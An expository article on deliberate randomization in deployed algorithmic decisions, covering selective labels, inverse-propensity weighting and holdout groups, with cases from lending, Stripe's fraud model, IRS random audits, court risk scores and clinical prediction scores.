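# Deliberate randomization in deployed algorithmic decisions

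## What it means to randomize a deployed decision

Deliberate randomization means letting chance settle part of a decision that an institution would otherwise make by a fixed procedure, with odds the institution sets. A bank does this when it approves a randomly chosen one in a hundred of the applicants its model would refuse, as does a court that shows judges a computed risk score in a random half of their cases. The two main reasons to randomize are to learn what would have happened to the people an institution normally turns away, and to keep many institutions from all turning away the same people. These aims call for different kinds of randomness, so a system that serves one may not serve the other.

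The simplest fixed procedure is a lender's score and cut-off. The lender feeds an applicant's income, debts and credit history into a statistical model, which returns a score for how likely the applicant is to repay. Everyone at or above the cut-off gets a loan, and everyone else is refused. A procedure like this, which turns a person's data into a decision, is called a decision rule. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) writes this rule as O = 1{f(X) ≥ τ}, where X is the applicant's data, f is the model, τ is the cut-off, and O is 1 if the applicant gets a loan and 0 if not. The O stands for observation. Only people who get a loan can repay it or default, so the rule also determines whose repayment the lender can observe.

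In 2012, LendingClub, an American online lender, required a minimum credit score of 660. *Hidden Tails* (2026) follows 390,644 applications from that year. LendingClub issued 53,367 loans, of which 8,644 ended in default, and rejected the other 337,277 applications. None of the 180,903 applications with scores below 660 led to a loan. A person's counterfactual outcome is what would have happened to them if the institution had made the other decision. Because LendingClub made no exceptions to its minimum score, its loan records hold no direct evidence of this outcome for those 180,903 applications.

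Under a fixed rule, an applicant who misses the cut-off today will miss it again next week with the same data, and will miss it at any other lender that uses the same model and cut-off. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses "monoculture" to mean that the same algorithm, or a set of very similar ones, serves many decision-makers. It notes that by May 2023 over 60% of the Fortune 100 used the algorithms of one hiring vendor, HireVue. Under polyculture, decision-makers rely on different algorithms, which in the idealized case are independent of each other. Much real practice probably falls between the two, since different products can share components. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) hypothesized that systems with shared components will produce more uniform outcomes.

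The systemic exclusion rate is the share of people who were refused by every decision-maker that considered them. For m decision-makers, Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, write it as the average, over all people, of a product with one term per decision-maker, equal to 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, so a single approval makes a person's product zero. If every lender refuses three applicants in four and they all use the same rule, the rate is 75% however many lenders there are. If their refusals are independent, the rate is 0.75ᵐ, which is about 24% for five lenders and 0.3% for twenty.

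### What an institution can randomize

Randomization can apply to the decision itself, to whether anyone consults the model, to which model they consult, or to the order in which cases come up. The choice matters because randomizing one of these gives clean evidence only about that one.

The most direct approach is to randomize the decision itself, so that the lender approves some applicants below the cut-off by lot. This is a form of exploration, which means making a decision that does not look best now in order to learn from its result. The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) describes a basic method called ε-greedy, in which, with a small probability ε, the system picks uniformly at random among the available actions, and otherwise follows its default rule. With two actions and ε at 2%, an applicant below the cut-off has a 1% chance of a loan, and an applicant above it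 has a 1% chance of a refusal. A lender may well prefer to randomize only among applicants it would otherwise refuse.

A random decision can still use the score. *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (2025) describes a trial at a mental health centre that had limited capacity for extra outreach. The researchers randomly split people into a group eligible for the extra outreach and a group that would receive only the existing outreach. Within the eligible group, they chose people from across the tiers of predicted risk instead of only the top tier. This let them check the model's predictions and see at what level of risk the outreach helped most.

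The institution can instead leave the decision to its staff and randomize whether they see the model's advice. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides at a first hearing whether an arrested person goes free before trial, and on what terms. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial in which court employees calculated a risk score for every case but gave it to the judge only if the case number ended in an even digit. The odd-numbered cases formed a holdout, a random group to which the institution does not apply the model or its advice. In the first 1,891 cases, the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions.

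*AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026) analyses a comparable trial that the Swiss migration authority ran on about 2,000 refugee cases between 2020 and 2023. Each case had an equal chance of being recommended for the canton where an algorithm predicted the best employment result or for a canton drawn at random under the same quotas. Placement officers did not know which kind of recommendation they had received and could overrule either. They mostly followed the recommendations, and assignment to the algorithm raised the chance of placement in its chosen canton by about 88 percentage points. The share of months in work over three years rose by 2.2 percentage points, from 22.3%, with a confidence interval that only just excludes zero. This design tests the model and the staff's response to it together, so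 even an excellent algorithm would have shown no effect if the officers had ignored its recommendations.

Some tools serve a whole hospital or school, so nobody can keep individual patients or pupils from being exposed to them. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (2025) points out that randomization then has to be by site rather than by person.

An institution can also choose at random which model to use. This is possible when several models are about equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals, which is called model multiplicity. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) built two such models for a selective American university by training them on slightly different historical data. The models put over 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each of 19,545 applications, the researchers randomly chose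 which model's score admissions officers saw. They held that it would be unethical to show officers a score they knew to be worse for the applicant, and choosing between two equally good models avoided this. On average, the more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission. Officers treated the score as one input among many. If the score alone decided admission, the same random choice would change who gets in. *On Fairness, Diversity and Randomness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2017) considers systems of this kind, which pick one model at random from a diverse set.

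When places are limited, who gets one can depend on the order in which decisions are made. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) gives an example with two firms that each hire one of three candidates. Firm 1 ranks them A, B, C, and Firm 2 ranks them A, C, B. If Firm 1 picks first, it takes A, Firm 2 takes C, and B has no job. If Firm 2 picks first, it takes A, Firm 1 takes B, and C has no job. Tossing a coin for the first pick would give B and C an even chance of a job, even though neither ranking is random. If both firms used the same ranking, the coin toss would not affect who ends up without a job. A single agency can randomize its own queue by considering eligible people in random order until it has filled its places.

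### What each aim requires

An institution that wants to learn about a decision it rarely takes has to give each person a known chance, above zero, of receiving it. The propensity is the known probability with which the system gave a particular person a particular decision. In *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt*, Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016) describe a Microsoft system that logs the circumstances, the action, the result, and the probability with which it chose that action. They can use this log to estimate how a quite different rule would have performed, without running it.

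The method fails if any action has zero probability, and logging more data under the same rule does not fix this. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) calls the requirement of nonzero probability common support, and notes that existing methods cannot evaluate actions that a completely deterministic rule never tried. This was the case for LendingClub's applicants below 660.

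The propensity must be known as well as positive, and a designer who sets the odds and has the system make the draw knows it by construction. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) adds that with such a draw, once the analyst accounts for the recorded circumstances, nothing else about the person can have influenced which action they got. In Dane County, that guarantee covers only whether a case came with a score, which the case number decided, so comparing cases with and without a score is sound. The judge decided bail, partly on the basis of police affidavits and lawyers' remarks that the researchers did not have. Imai and colleagues therefore needed further assumptions to answer questions about the bail decision, and they tested how far their results depended on those assumptions.

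Randomizing to make institutions' decisions less correlated instead requires their random draws to be independent of each other. Two lenders, for example, must not share the same draw. Nobody has to record the odds for this purpose.

Suppose ten lenders buy their decisions from one vendor. The vendor approves each applicant below the cut-off with a 5% probability and records that probability, but it draws once per applicant and sends the same result to all ten lenders. This is good enough for learning, since some low scorers get loans with a known probability. It does very little about exclusion, because all ten lenders still refuse the same 95% of applicants below the cut-off. If each lender drew independently, about 60% (0.95¹⁰) would be refused by all ten.

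In hiring, luck can carry over from one employer to another. The vendor pymetrics, whose records Bommasani and colleagues studied, scores applicants on how they play a set of online games. It stores the results and reuses them if the person applies to another of its clients within 330 days, so someone who happens to play badly one afternoon can be at a disadvantage with several employers.

Conversely, lenders can use different rules without randomizing individual decisions. Suppose ten lenders each draw a rule at random, once, from a large pool of unrelated rules and keep it permanently. If each refuses three applicants in four, only about 6% of applicants are refused by all ten. Yet after that first draw, every applicant's chance of approval at any given lender is 0 or 1, and no lender finds out how the people it refused would have repaid unless the ten pool their records. Hedden and Raghavan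 make the general point that a polyculture need not involve chance and a monoculture need not be deterministic.

Independent draws also achieve little if the options are all alike. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated firms that each picked a language model at random to rank résumés and then interviewed the top quarter. With twenty firms, around 20% of applicants still got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the rankings were independent.

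### Chance that nobody designed

Deliberate randomization differs in practice from the unpredictability that many decision systems already have. In *Systemizing Multiplicity*, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025) reserve the word "randomness" for variation that someone controls on purpose, and call the uncontrolled kind "arbitrariness".

Language models are the most familiar new source of accidental noise. They produce text by sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how random the sampling is. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured how often two OpenAI models, acting as graders, changed their verdict when given the same question again. At temperature 1, the rate was 13 to 14% for both. At temperature 0, which in principle removes the sampling, the rate was still 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, probably because of rounding differences and the way the provider batches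 requests.

The firm using the model may not be able to set the temperature. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o-series and GPT-5 models did not support the setting, and that DeepSeek's reasoning model accepted a value but ignored it. In hiring, *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) makes no claim about how consistent one of its models was between runs, even at temperature 0, because the researchers sent each request only once. An employer that screens each application once also can't tell how much its model's results would vary between runs.

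Noise like this is a poor basis for learning. Nobody set or recorded the odds that a verdict would change, and for many cases they may be close to zero. At temperature 0, GPT-4.1-mini never changed its verdict on 22 of the 29 questions, while on one question it flipped half the time. An employer could estimate the odds by running every file many times and counting the verdicts, but it would then have done most of the work of designing a lottery. Accidental noise may slightly help decorrelate employers' decisions, provided that each employer runs its own query.

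Human inconsistency is arguably more useful, since it did keep institutions from all making the same decisions. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that judges disagree with each other and with their own past rulings, but they do not accept this as a substitute for deliberate randomization, because social bias concentrates the bad outcomes on people from marginalized groups, whereas a designer can choose who gets what chance. Human variation also provides no known propensity, the probability that a given person would receive a given decision. A lenient loan officer may have noticed something about an applicant that was never recorded in the file, and then the approved and refused applicants differ in ways an analyst cannot see.

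Designed randomness does not require a random number generator. Dane County used only case numbers to decide whether the judge in a case received a score. A court employee assigned the numbers in sequence and nobody else knew which number was next, so prosecutors could not influence whether the judge would have a score. Each case had a one-half chance of getting one, and anyone could check this afterwards.

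### Where randomization is ordinary and where it is rare

Online services routinely randomize. In an A/B test, two versions of a system run side by side on random shares of the traffic, a method that Agarwal and colleagues described as common in 2016. Tax authorities select some returns for audit at random. Some public schools and medical schools have admitted students by lottery, and hospitals used lotteries to allocate COVID-19 treatments.

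Fixed cut-offs are still usual when a score decides who gets an interview or a scarce medical resource. Even in advertising, where a single decision matters little, the highest bidder in a real-time auction always wins. *Breaking Determinism* (2025) reports that business and performance constraints often rule out randomizing the result. Trials in public agencies are recent and few. Imai and colleagues knew of no earlier randomized trial of an algorithmic risk score's effect on judges, and Bansak and colleagues still described field evidence of their kind as rare in 2026.

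## Outcomes that refusals leave unobserved, and how random approvals recover them

A lender sees repayment only on the loans it makes. Its records therefore have selective labels, meaning that the outcome (the "label" in machine learning) is recorded only for people who received one of the possible decisions. Courts and hospitals have the same problem. A court sees whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if the judge releases them, and a hospital gets a final diagnosis only for patients it sends for testing.

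### How retraining confirms the old rule

Suppose the lender regularly retrains its model on the records of approved applicants, after waiting a year or two to see who repays. If the old model was too generous to some kind of applicant, defaults pile up and the next model scores such people lower. But the lender can't correct a model that was too harsh on some kind of applicant in the same way, because it made them no loans and so has no repayments on record that would raise their scores.

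*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* gives a small example in which every applicant would repay. Applicants differ only in a feature x, which is −1 for 90% of them and 1 for the other 10%. The model has one adjustable number θ, between 0 and a maximum B, and predicts that an applicant will repay with probability σ(θx), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The lender approves everyone for whom θx is at least 0, so it approves all applicants if θ is 0 and only those with x = 1 if θ is positive.

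Retraining chooses the θ with the smallest average loss, where the loss penalizes inaccurate predictions. If the lender could see all outcomes, the average loss would be 0.9·log(1 + e^θ) + 0.1·log(1 + e^−θ). This rises with θ over the whole permitted range, so the lender would choose 0 and approve everyone. But a lender that starts with a positive θ sees outcomes only for applicants with x = 1, all of whom repay. Their average loss is log(1 + e^−θ), which falls as θ grows, so retraining pushes θ up to B. If B is 5, the new model predicts a 0.7% chance of repayment for applicants with x = −1, all of whom would repay. The next round produces the same records, so retraining gives the same model.

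More data would not help, because the calculation already uses exact averages, as if the lender had unlimited applicants. Another million loans would only confirm that people with x = 1 repay. The example also does not depend on a performative effect, which is a change in the outcome caused by acting on the prediction.

This example is deliberately extreme, though. The model can adjust only θ, so it cannot raise its prediction for one kind of applicant without lowering it for the other. Good outcomes among approved applicants therefore make it predict worse outcomes for refused ones. A model with a second adjustable number could fit the same records equally well while predicting almost anything about the refused applicants. Its predictions for them would then depend on its built-in assumptions, since the lender has no data about them.

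A more realistic simulation in *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) showed smaller but still large damage. The simulated lender retrained its model after each of 500 batches of applicants. The model improved as loans accumulated, but the default rate among the applicants it rated safest stayed about 6 percentage points higher than for a model trained on everyone's outcomes. The lender would not have seen the problem in its own records, because the model appeared to select people with a default rate of 1.4% when tested on past borrowers. On a representative set of applicants, the rate was 21%. The loss from missing outcomes was greatest when the lender accepted few applicants.

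In *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems*, Chien, Roberts and Ustun (2023) use "censoring" to mean that every successive model refuses a group, so the lender never observes an outcome from it. They connect this to the roughly 26 million American consumers who cannot get credit because they have no credit history, and cannot build a history without credit.

A modest error in the records can be enough to make a lender permanently refuse a whole group. In one of the researchers' examples, 70 of 100 people in a group repay, but faulty records show 40% of those repayers as defaulters. The lender sees 42 repayments out of 100, below its cut-off of one half, so it refuses the whole group from then on and gets no further records that could correct the figure. A temporary change of policy can have the same effect. When the researchers changed a simulated lender's approval criteria only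 in the first period, every later model refused everyone in one group.

Their main simulation ran for 12 periods with 100 new applicants in each. The lender's first data set left out all the good borrowers from a group that made up 15% of the population. The lender then approved nobody from that group in any period, whereas a lender that started with sound data approved 59% of the group's applicants. The usual performance measure, the AUC, did not reveal the problem. The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen repayer above a randomly chosen defaulter, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. It was 0.795 when calculated from the lender's own loans, but 0.671 on an unbiased sample.

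A lender that refuses a whole group may be right that its members would default, but it cannot tell from its own records. When Chien and colleagues had the simulated lender approve 1% of its refusals at random, the true AUC rose to 0.738 and the approval rate in the excluded group rose from zero to about 15%.

### Weighting the random approvals

Suppose a lender refuses 10,000 people in a year and then approves 200 of them at random. The lender records each person's propensity, or chance of being approved, as 2%. Each approved person therefore represents 50 of the 10,000. If 150 of the 200 repay, the lender can estimate that about 7,500 of the 10,000, or 75%, would have repaid.

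The same reasoning works when propensities differ from person to person. Let Yᵢ be 1 if applicant i would repay a loan and 0 if not, let Aᵢ be 1 if the draw gives applicant i a loan and 0 if not, and let pᵢ be the propensity. For N applicants, the inverse-propensity estimate of the share who would repay is

(1/N) Σ AᵢYᵢ/pᵢ.

The lender can estimate outcomes for all applicants by weighting each approved applicant's outcome by the inverse of their chance of approval, which survey statisticians call the Horvitz–Thompson estimate. An applicant approved with a 2% chance counts 50 times, and one approved with a 10% chance counts 10 times. Applicants who got no loan contribute zero, so the lender doesn't need their outcomes.

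The estimate is unbiased, which means that its average over all the draws the lender might have made equals the true share. Whether applicant i would repay is fixed before the draw, and only Aᵢ is random. Since Aᵢ is 1 with probability pᵢ and otherwise 0, its average is pᵢ. The average of AᵢYᵢ/pᵢ is therefore pᵢYᵢ/pᵢ = Yᵢ, and the average of the whole estimate is (1/N) ΣYᵢ, the true share. This holds even if the lender's model is poor or the approved and refused applicants differ.

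The weighted estimate requires every pᵢ to be above zero. If the lender has a fixed minimum score, as LendingClub did, Aᵢ is zero for everyone below it in every possible draw, and no weight can correct for that. Keeping these applicants in N would amount to assuming that they all default. Dropping them gives a sound estimate, but only for the applicants who remain.

To estimate from the same records how much it would earn with a lower cut-off, the lender replaces Yᵢ with the profit or loss on each loan and sums over only the applicants whom that cut-off would admit.

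Small propensities make the estimate less precise. If the lender makes a separate draw for each applicant, the variance of the estimate is (1/N²) Σ Yᵢ²(1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ. The factor (1 − p)/p is 1 when p is 50%, 49 when p is 2%, and 9,999 when p is 0.01%. At 0.01%, one repaid loan counts as 10,000, and chance largely determines whether a given year's data include such a loan.

In the example, the lender fixed the number of loans at 200, so the standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) is √(0.75 × 0.25/200), or about 3 percentage points. If the lender had instead approved each applicant independently with a 2% probability, the number of loans would vary around 200, and the formula above would have a standard error of about 6 points.

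The doubly robust estimate recovers much of this precision. The lender predicts an outcome mᵢ for every refused applicant, then uses the random approvals to correct for errors in the predictions: (1/N) Σ [mᵢ + Aᵢ(Yᵢ − mᵢ)/pᵢ]. If the propensities are right, the prediction errors cancel out on average, however bad the predictions are. The estimate is also sound if the propensities are wrong but the predictions are right, which is why it is called doubly robust. It is more precise because it multiplies only the prediction errors by 1/pᵢ, not the whole outcomes. Even a crude prediction helps. If the lender makes separate 2% draws and predicts a 70% chance of repayment for everyone, the standard error falls from about 6 points to about 3, although the prediction is 5 points too low.

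### What a test costs and how much it can tell

Suppose that a repaid loan earns the lender 100 and a default loses it 500. If r is the share of borrowers who repay, lending breaks even when 100r = 500(1 − r), so r must be at least 83.3%. The 150 repaid loans earn 15,000 and the 50 defaults lose 25,000, so the test costs the lender 10,000. Defaulting also damages the borrowers' credit records. With a standard error of 3 points, the 95% confidence interval for the repayment share runs from about 69% to 81%. The whole interval is below break-even, which is good evidence that the lender should not start lending to refused applicants in general. Lending to all 10,000 applicants would have lost about 500,000.

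Some groups may be worth lending to even if the average borrower is not. Suppose 50 of the 200 borrowers had thin files, meaning very little credit history. Of these, 45 (90%) repaid, and the lender earned an average of 40 per loan to this group. Of the other 150 borrowers, only 105 (70%) repaid.

Fifty loans are too few to settle whether the lender should start approving thin-file applicants. The standard error is about 4 points, so the interval runs from 82% to 98% and includes rates below break-even. (Wilson's method, which is more reliable for small samples with shares near 100%, gives 79% to 96%.) If the group's true repayment rate were exactly break-even, 45 or more of the 50 loans would still be repaid about one time in seven. The evidence is weaker still if the lender noticed the thin-file group only after looking through the results, because a lender that compares enough groups will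 usually find one that did well by luck.

If thin-file applicants repay 90% of the time, the lender needs roughly 200 loans to them for a four-in-five chance of an interval that lies entirely above break-even. Thin-file applicants are about a quarter of the refusals, so at a uniform propensity the lender would have to approve 8% of everyone it refuses, or 800 loans, at a cost of about 40,000. It would lose much less by raising the propensity to 8% for thin-file applicants and leaving it at 2% for the rest. The 200 thin-file loans would then earn 8,000 and the other 150 would lose 12,000, for a net cost of 4,000. If thin-file applicants repaid only 75% of the time, the net cost would be 22,000. Some algorithms extend this approach by adjusting the odds as results come in.

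The lender should base the size of the test on the smallest group it wants to learn about, rather than on the total number of refusals. Learning about a very small group can take a long time. Chien and colleagues consider a lender that approves, at random, 1% of the applicants it would otherwise refuse, and a group that makes up 1% of those applicants. Only one in 10,000 of these applicants is then a member of the group who gets a loan. A lender with 100 such applicants per period would wait 100 periods, on average, for its first loan to the group, and one loan would not be enough to change the model.

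### Letting through payments that a fraud model would block

Stripe processes online payments for other businesses and blocks those that its model scores as likely fraud. It normally finds out about fraud when a cardholder disputes a charge, and nobody disputes a charge that never went through. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a 2018 talk by Manapat, a manager at Stripe, describes how the company retrained its model after a year with the same features, algorithm and amount of data. The new model was much worse, first in validation and then in production. The old model had been blocking payments throughout the period that supplied the new training data, so much of the fraud was missing from that data. Manapat did not think that fraudsters had changed their behaviour enough to explain the drop.

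Stripe's first remedy was to let through a random 5% of the payments it would otherwise block. Manapat used invented figures to show how this lets Stripe estimate the model's performance. Of a million payments, 900,000 score below the cut-off of 50, and 10,000 of these are fraud. The other 100,000 score above it. Stripe lets 5,000 of them through, and 4,000 are fraud. Because Stripe lets through one in 20, each of these frauds represents 20, so the estimate is 80,000 frauds above the cut-off and 90,000 in total. By this estimate, the model catches 80,000 of the 90,000 frauds, or 89%, and 80% of the payments it would block are fraud. When Stripe trains the next model, it gives each payment let through from above the cut-off a weight of 20, and each payment below the cut-off a weight of 1.

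If Stripe approves a uniform 5% of the payments it would otherwise block, much of the money goes to payments that are almost certainly fraud. Stripe therefore made the probability of approval, or propensity, fall as the fraud score rises. It approves the largest share just above the cut-off, where the model is least certain, and perhaps one in 1,000 or one in 10,000 at a score of 100. For each payment it logs the score, the propensity, the decision the old rule would have made and the actual decision. Manapat suggested setting a budget for this deliberately accepted fraud, such as $10,000 a month.

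Stripe can use that log to assess a cut-off of 40 or 62, or a new model, whereas an A/B test compares only the versions the company runs.

Stripe tracked the model's accuracy over a rolling 90-day window, and the estimates fluctuated widely. A payment let through with a propensity of one in 10,000 has a weight of 10,000, so a single such payment entering or leaving the window could change the estimate. This is the variance problem from the formula above, and the remedy is to set a minimum propensity suited to the volume of data.

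The other problem is that payments are not independent. A fraudster whose card fails will often try it again, perhaps ten times. If Stripe made a fresh draw each time, the ten results would not count as ten separate pieces of evidence. Manapat advised making one draw for the whole payment session and allowing or blocking every payment in it. A lender faces the same problem if refused applicants can reapply. With a fresh 2% draw each time, someone who applied ten times would have about an 18% chance of a loan, so the weight of 50 implied by a 2% chance would be much too high.

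Stripe has not published what the random approvals cost it. Stripe's *How we built it* puts the share of legitimate payments that its fraud system wrongly blocks at 0.1%, a figure that nobody could calculate from completed payments alone.

### Random tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can tell whether a tax return is accurate only by auditing it. Most of its audits target returns that look suspicious, so a model trained on those audits would have the same blind spot as the lender's. To avoid this, the IRS also audits a random sample of returns each year under its National Research Program. It groups returns by income, tax credits claimed and similar characteristics, draws at random from each group, and has examiners check the selected returns almost line by line. The agency trains the risk score behind many of its targeted audits on these random audits, not the targeted ones,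 according to *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022), a study written with IRS staff.

The random audits also contribute to the official estimate of the tax gap, the difference between what taxpayers owe and what they pay on time. The estimated gap averaged $496 billion a year for 2014 to 2016.

To estimate what is lost through randomization, Henderson and colleagues treated the random audits from 2006 to 2014 as the whole population of taxpayers and used different methods to choose 600 returns a year from it. They then compared the money recovered, the share of audits that changed the tax owed by less than $200, and the accuracy of each method's estimate of average underpayment.

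| Method of choosing returns | Recovered over nine years | Audits with almost no change | Average error of the estimate | Spread of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purely at random | $12.7 million | 53.1% | 1.5% | 14.7% |
| Highest predicted underpayment | $43.6 million | 36.5% | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| Weighted random draw | $40.5 million | 38.3% | 0.6% | 24.5% |

Purely random audits recovered less than a third as much money as targeted ones, and more than half of them fell on people who had paid almost exactly what they owed. Targeting only the highest predictions recovered the most money but gave a badly biased picture of the population. That picture also looked misleadingly precise, because its spread was the smallest of the three methods.

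The weighted draw was a compromise between pure targeting and random sampling. The researchers sorted returns into bands of predicted underpayment, gave the higher bands a greater chance of selection, and drew at random within each band. Every return had a known chance above zero, so they could weight their estimates by inverse propensity. The draw recovered over 90% as much money as pure targeting. The estimates had almost no bias, but their spread was 1.7 times that of a purely random sample because low-risk returns had small chances of selection. These results come from a replay with small samples, so the ratios are more informative than the dollar amounts.

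The IRS has been cutting its random sample. The sample had about 45,000 returns for tax year 2001, between 12,500 and 14,200 a year from 2006 to 2015, and around 4,000 in 2017 and 2018, according to *Tax Gap* (2024) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. For 2021, the IRS selected 1,500 returns at random within groups that a model had helped define, so that every return had some chance of selection. It added 2,500 returns that the model rated likely to produce a large change in tax.

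Officials told GAO that the smaller samples would make the tax-gap estimate less certain and might also weaken estimates for particular types of income. The sample used to include more than 2,500 returns claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-income workers, and now includes fewer than 500 a year. Staff shortages probably add to the pressure. CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds* reports that the agency lost thousands of auditors and other staff, and that audits brought in $3.5 billion less in fiscal 2025.

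Random selection also doesn't make an institution's observations of the selected cases more accurate. Examiners miss some underpayment even in randomly selected audits, so the IRS applies a statistical adjustment that raises its estimate of underreported individual income tax from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. Almost half of the estimate comes from this adjustment rather than from what auditors found.

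### Random acceptance in lending

Evidence from actual loans is scarcer. Kozodoi and colleagues, some of whom worked at the online lender Monedo, had data on 59,593 applications for small loans in Spain. Monedo had approved 1,967 of them, or 3.3%, at random. This random sample represents all applicants, including those the lender would have accepted anyway. The researchers knew of only one earlier series of studies with comparable data, by Banasik, Crook and their colleagues.

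Of the randomly approved borrowers, 66% fell at least three months behind on their payments, compared with 39% of those Monedo approved in the normal way, so the model was clearly distinguishing good risks from bad. Kozodoi and colleagues put Monedo's historical acceptance rate at 20 to 40%. If that rate applied to these applicants, about 73 to 84% of those Monedo refused would have fallen behind. On that estimate, most refusals were right by the lender's standard, but a substantial minority of the refused applicants would have repaid, and Monedo's ordinary records could not have shown how many.

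The study does not give the cost of the random loans, so this estimate is rough. Of the 1,967 random loans, 66% failed, compared with 39% of normal approvals, a difference of about 530 bad loans. The researchers assumed an average loan of $375 in their profit calculations, based on US data. If Monedo's loans averaged that amount and it recovered nothing from the bad ones, the extra loss of principal was about $200,000.

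The random approvals let Monedo check its other methods against actual outcomes. When the researchers tested a model on past borrowers only, their estimate of its AUC was off by about 0.12, a large error for a measure that in practice runs from 0.5 to 1. They also tested techniques for guessing whether refused applicants would have repaid, which lenders use as a substitute for random approvals. The best of these techniques reduced the default rate among the applicants a model would accept from 23.9% to 22.1%. Assuming that every refused applicant would default raised it to 31.4%.

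In the same comparison, the doubly robust estimate missed the true default rate among accepted applicants by about 12 percentage points, while an estimate that left out refused applicants missed it by less than 4. This is weak evidence against using the doubly robust method with random approvals, because the researchers reserved the 1,967 random loans for measuring error and applied the method only to Monedo's ordinary decisions. Nobody had set or recorded propensities for those decisions, so the method used estimated propensities, along with predictions from over 2,400 features, and had no random approvals to correct either.

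## Holdout groups for risk scores that change what they predict

A lender can't observe whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. A hospital usually can observe what happens to the patients it scores, but the score may have changed those outcomes. If doctors treat the patients with high scores and the treatment works, the records will show high-risk patients staying well. Random approvals can't correct this performative effect, because they supply missing outcomes and here none are missing. The hospital needs outcomes from some patients whose care the score did not influence.

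### How retraining can erase a real risk

Pre-eclampsia is a dangerous complication of pregnancy involving high blood pressure. Aspirin lowers the risk but carries a slight risk too, so doctors give it only to women who seem likely to need it. The ASPRE score helps doctors identify these women, using measurements from scans in early pregnancy. *Holdout Sets for Safe Predictive Model Updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2025) uses the score in a deliberately exaggerated example.

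Among women with a particular set of measurements, for example, 60% might develop pre-eclampsia under ordinary care, in which doctors already give some of them aspirin. Once the score flags these women, doctors give aspirin to nearly all of them and the rate falls to 2%. The hospital then refits the score to its latest records, and the new score rates them as safe. Doctors who trust it give them less aspirin than they would have given without any score, and the rate climbs to perhaps 70%, higher than before the score existed. This error is larger when the treatment works better.

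Scotland's health service has had to deal with the same problem in SPARRA, a score already in use that predicts whether a person will need emergency hospital admission in the next 12 months. The public health agency calculates it monthly for almost the whole population, and family doctors can look it up. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (Liley, Bohner and colleagues, 2024) describes the fourth version, which was built from the 2013–2018 records of about 4.8 million people. Doctors could see scores from the third version throughout those years. If they had used those scores to prevent admissions among people with some risk factor, that factor would look harmless in the new training data.

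Liley and colleagues proposed showing doctors whichever of the two scores was higher. This protects people whose risk the new version underestimates, but makes the scores slightly less accurate overall. The higher of two estimates tends to be too high, and Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues, some of whom also worked on SPARRA, considered the method acceptable for one update but unworkable in the longer term.

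Acting on a prediction can also make it come true. In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothetical hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the lungs, only to patients whose predicted chance of survival is at least 10%. Its model predicts 9% for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, so they don't get ECMO, and they die. After retraining on these deaths, the model predicts 0%. If ECMO improves in the meantime, the hospital won't learn that it could now save some of these patients. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* points out that a prediction can block learning even when it doesn't change the outcome. If a patient who would have died on ECMO dies without it, no one can tell from the records whether ECMO would have saved that patient.

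Checking a model's accuracy after deployment is a poor way to catch either problem. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) imagine a hospital that used to give radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. It then reserves the treatment for patients whom a model predicts will live longest, those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn it from the patients it helped most. These patients now die sooner, which widens the survival gap between the two groups, so the model's AUC stays high or even rises.

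The same researchers also prove a result about calibration, the match between predicted risks and observed rates. If a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start acting on it, then for every kind of patient, either the treatment stayed the same or the change made no difference. A useful model should therefore lose some calibration. Balcarcel and colleagues warn that when doctors respond to a model's septic shock warnings and prevent the shock, the model appears to overestimate risk, and the hospital may abandon a tool that was working.

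Retraining until the predictions match the outcomes doesn't solve the problem either. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues consider a patient with a 50% risk if untreated and 10% if fully treated, whose doctor treats more intensively when the score is higher. The score could settle at 30%, where the doctor gives a moderate treatment that leaves the patient with a 30% risk. The score then looks perfectly accurate, but the patient's risk is three times what it would be with full treatment.

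### Withholding the score but not the treatment

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues develop a remedy in which the hospital chooses some patients at random and does not calculate a score for them. A pregnant woman in this holdout gets no ASPRE score at her first scan. Her doctor assesses her as doctors did before the score existed and can still prescribe aspirin. To update the score, the hospital fits a new one only to the holdout's measurements and outcomes, then uses it for everyone except the next holdout.

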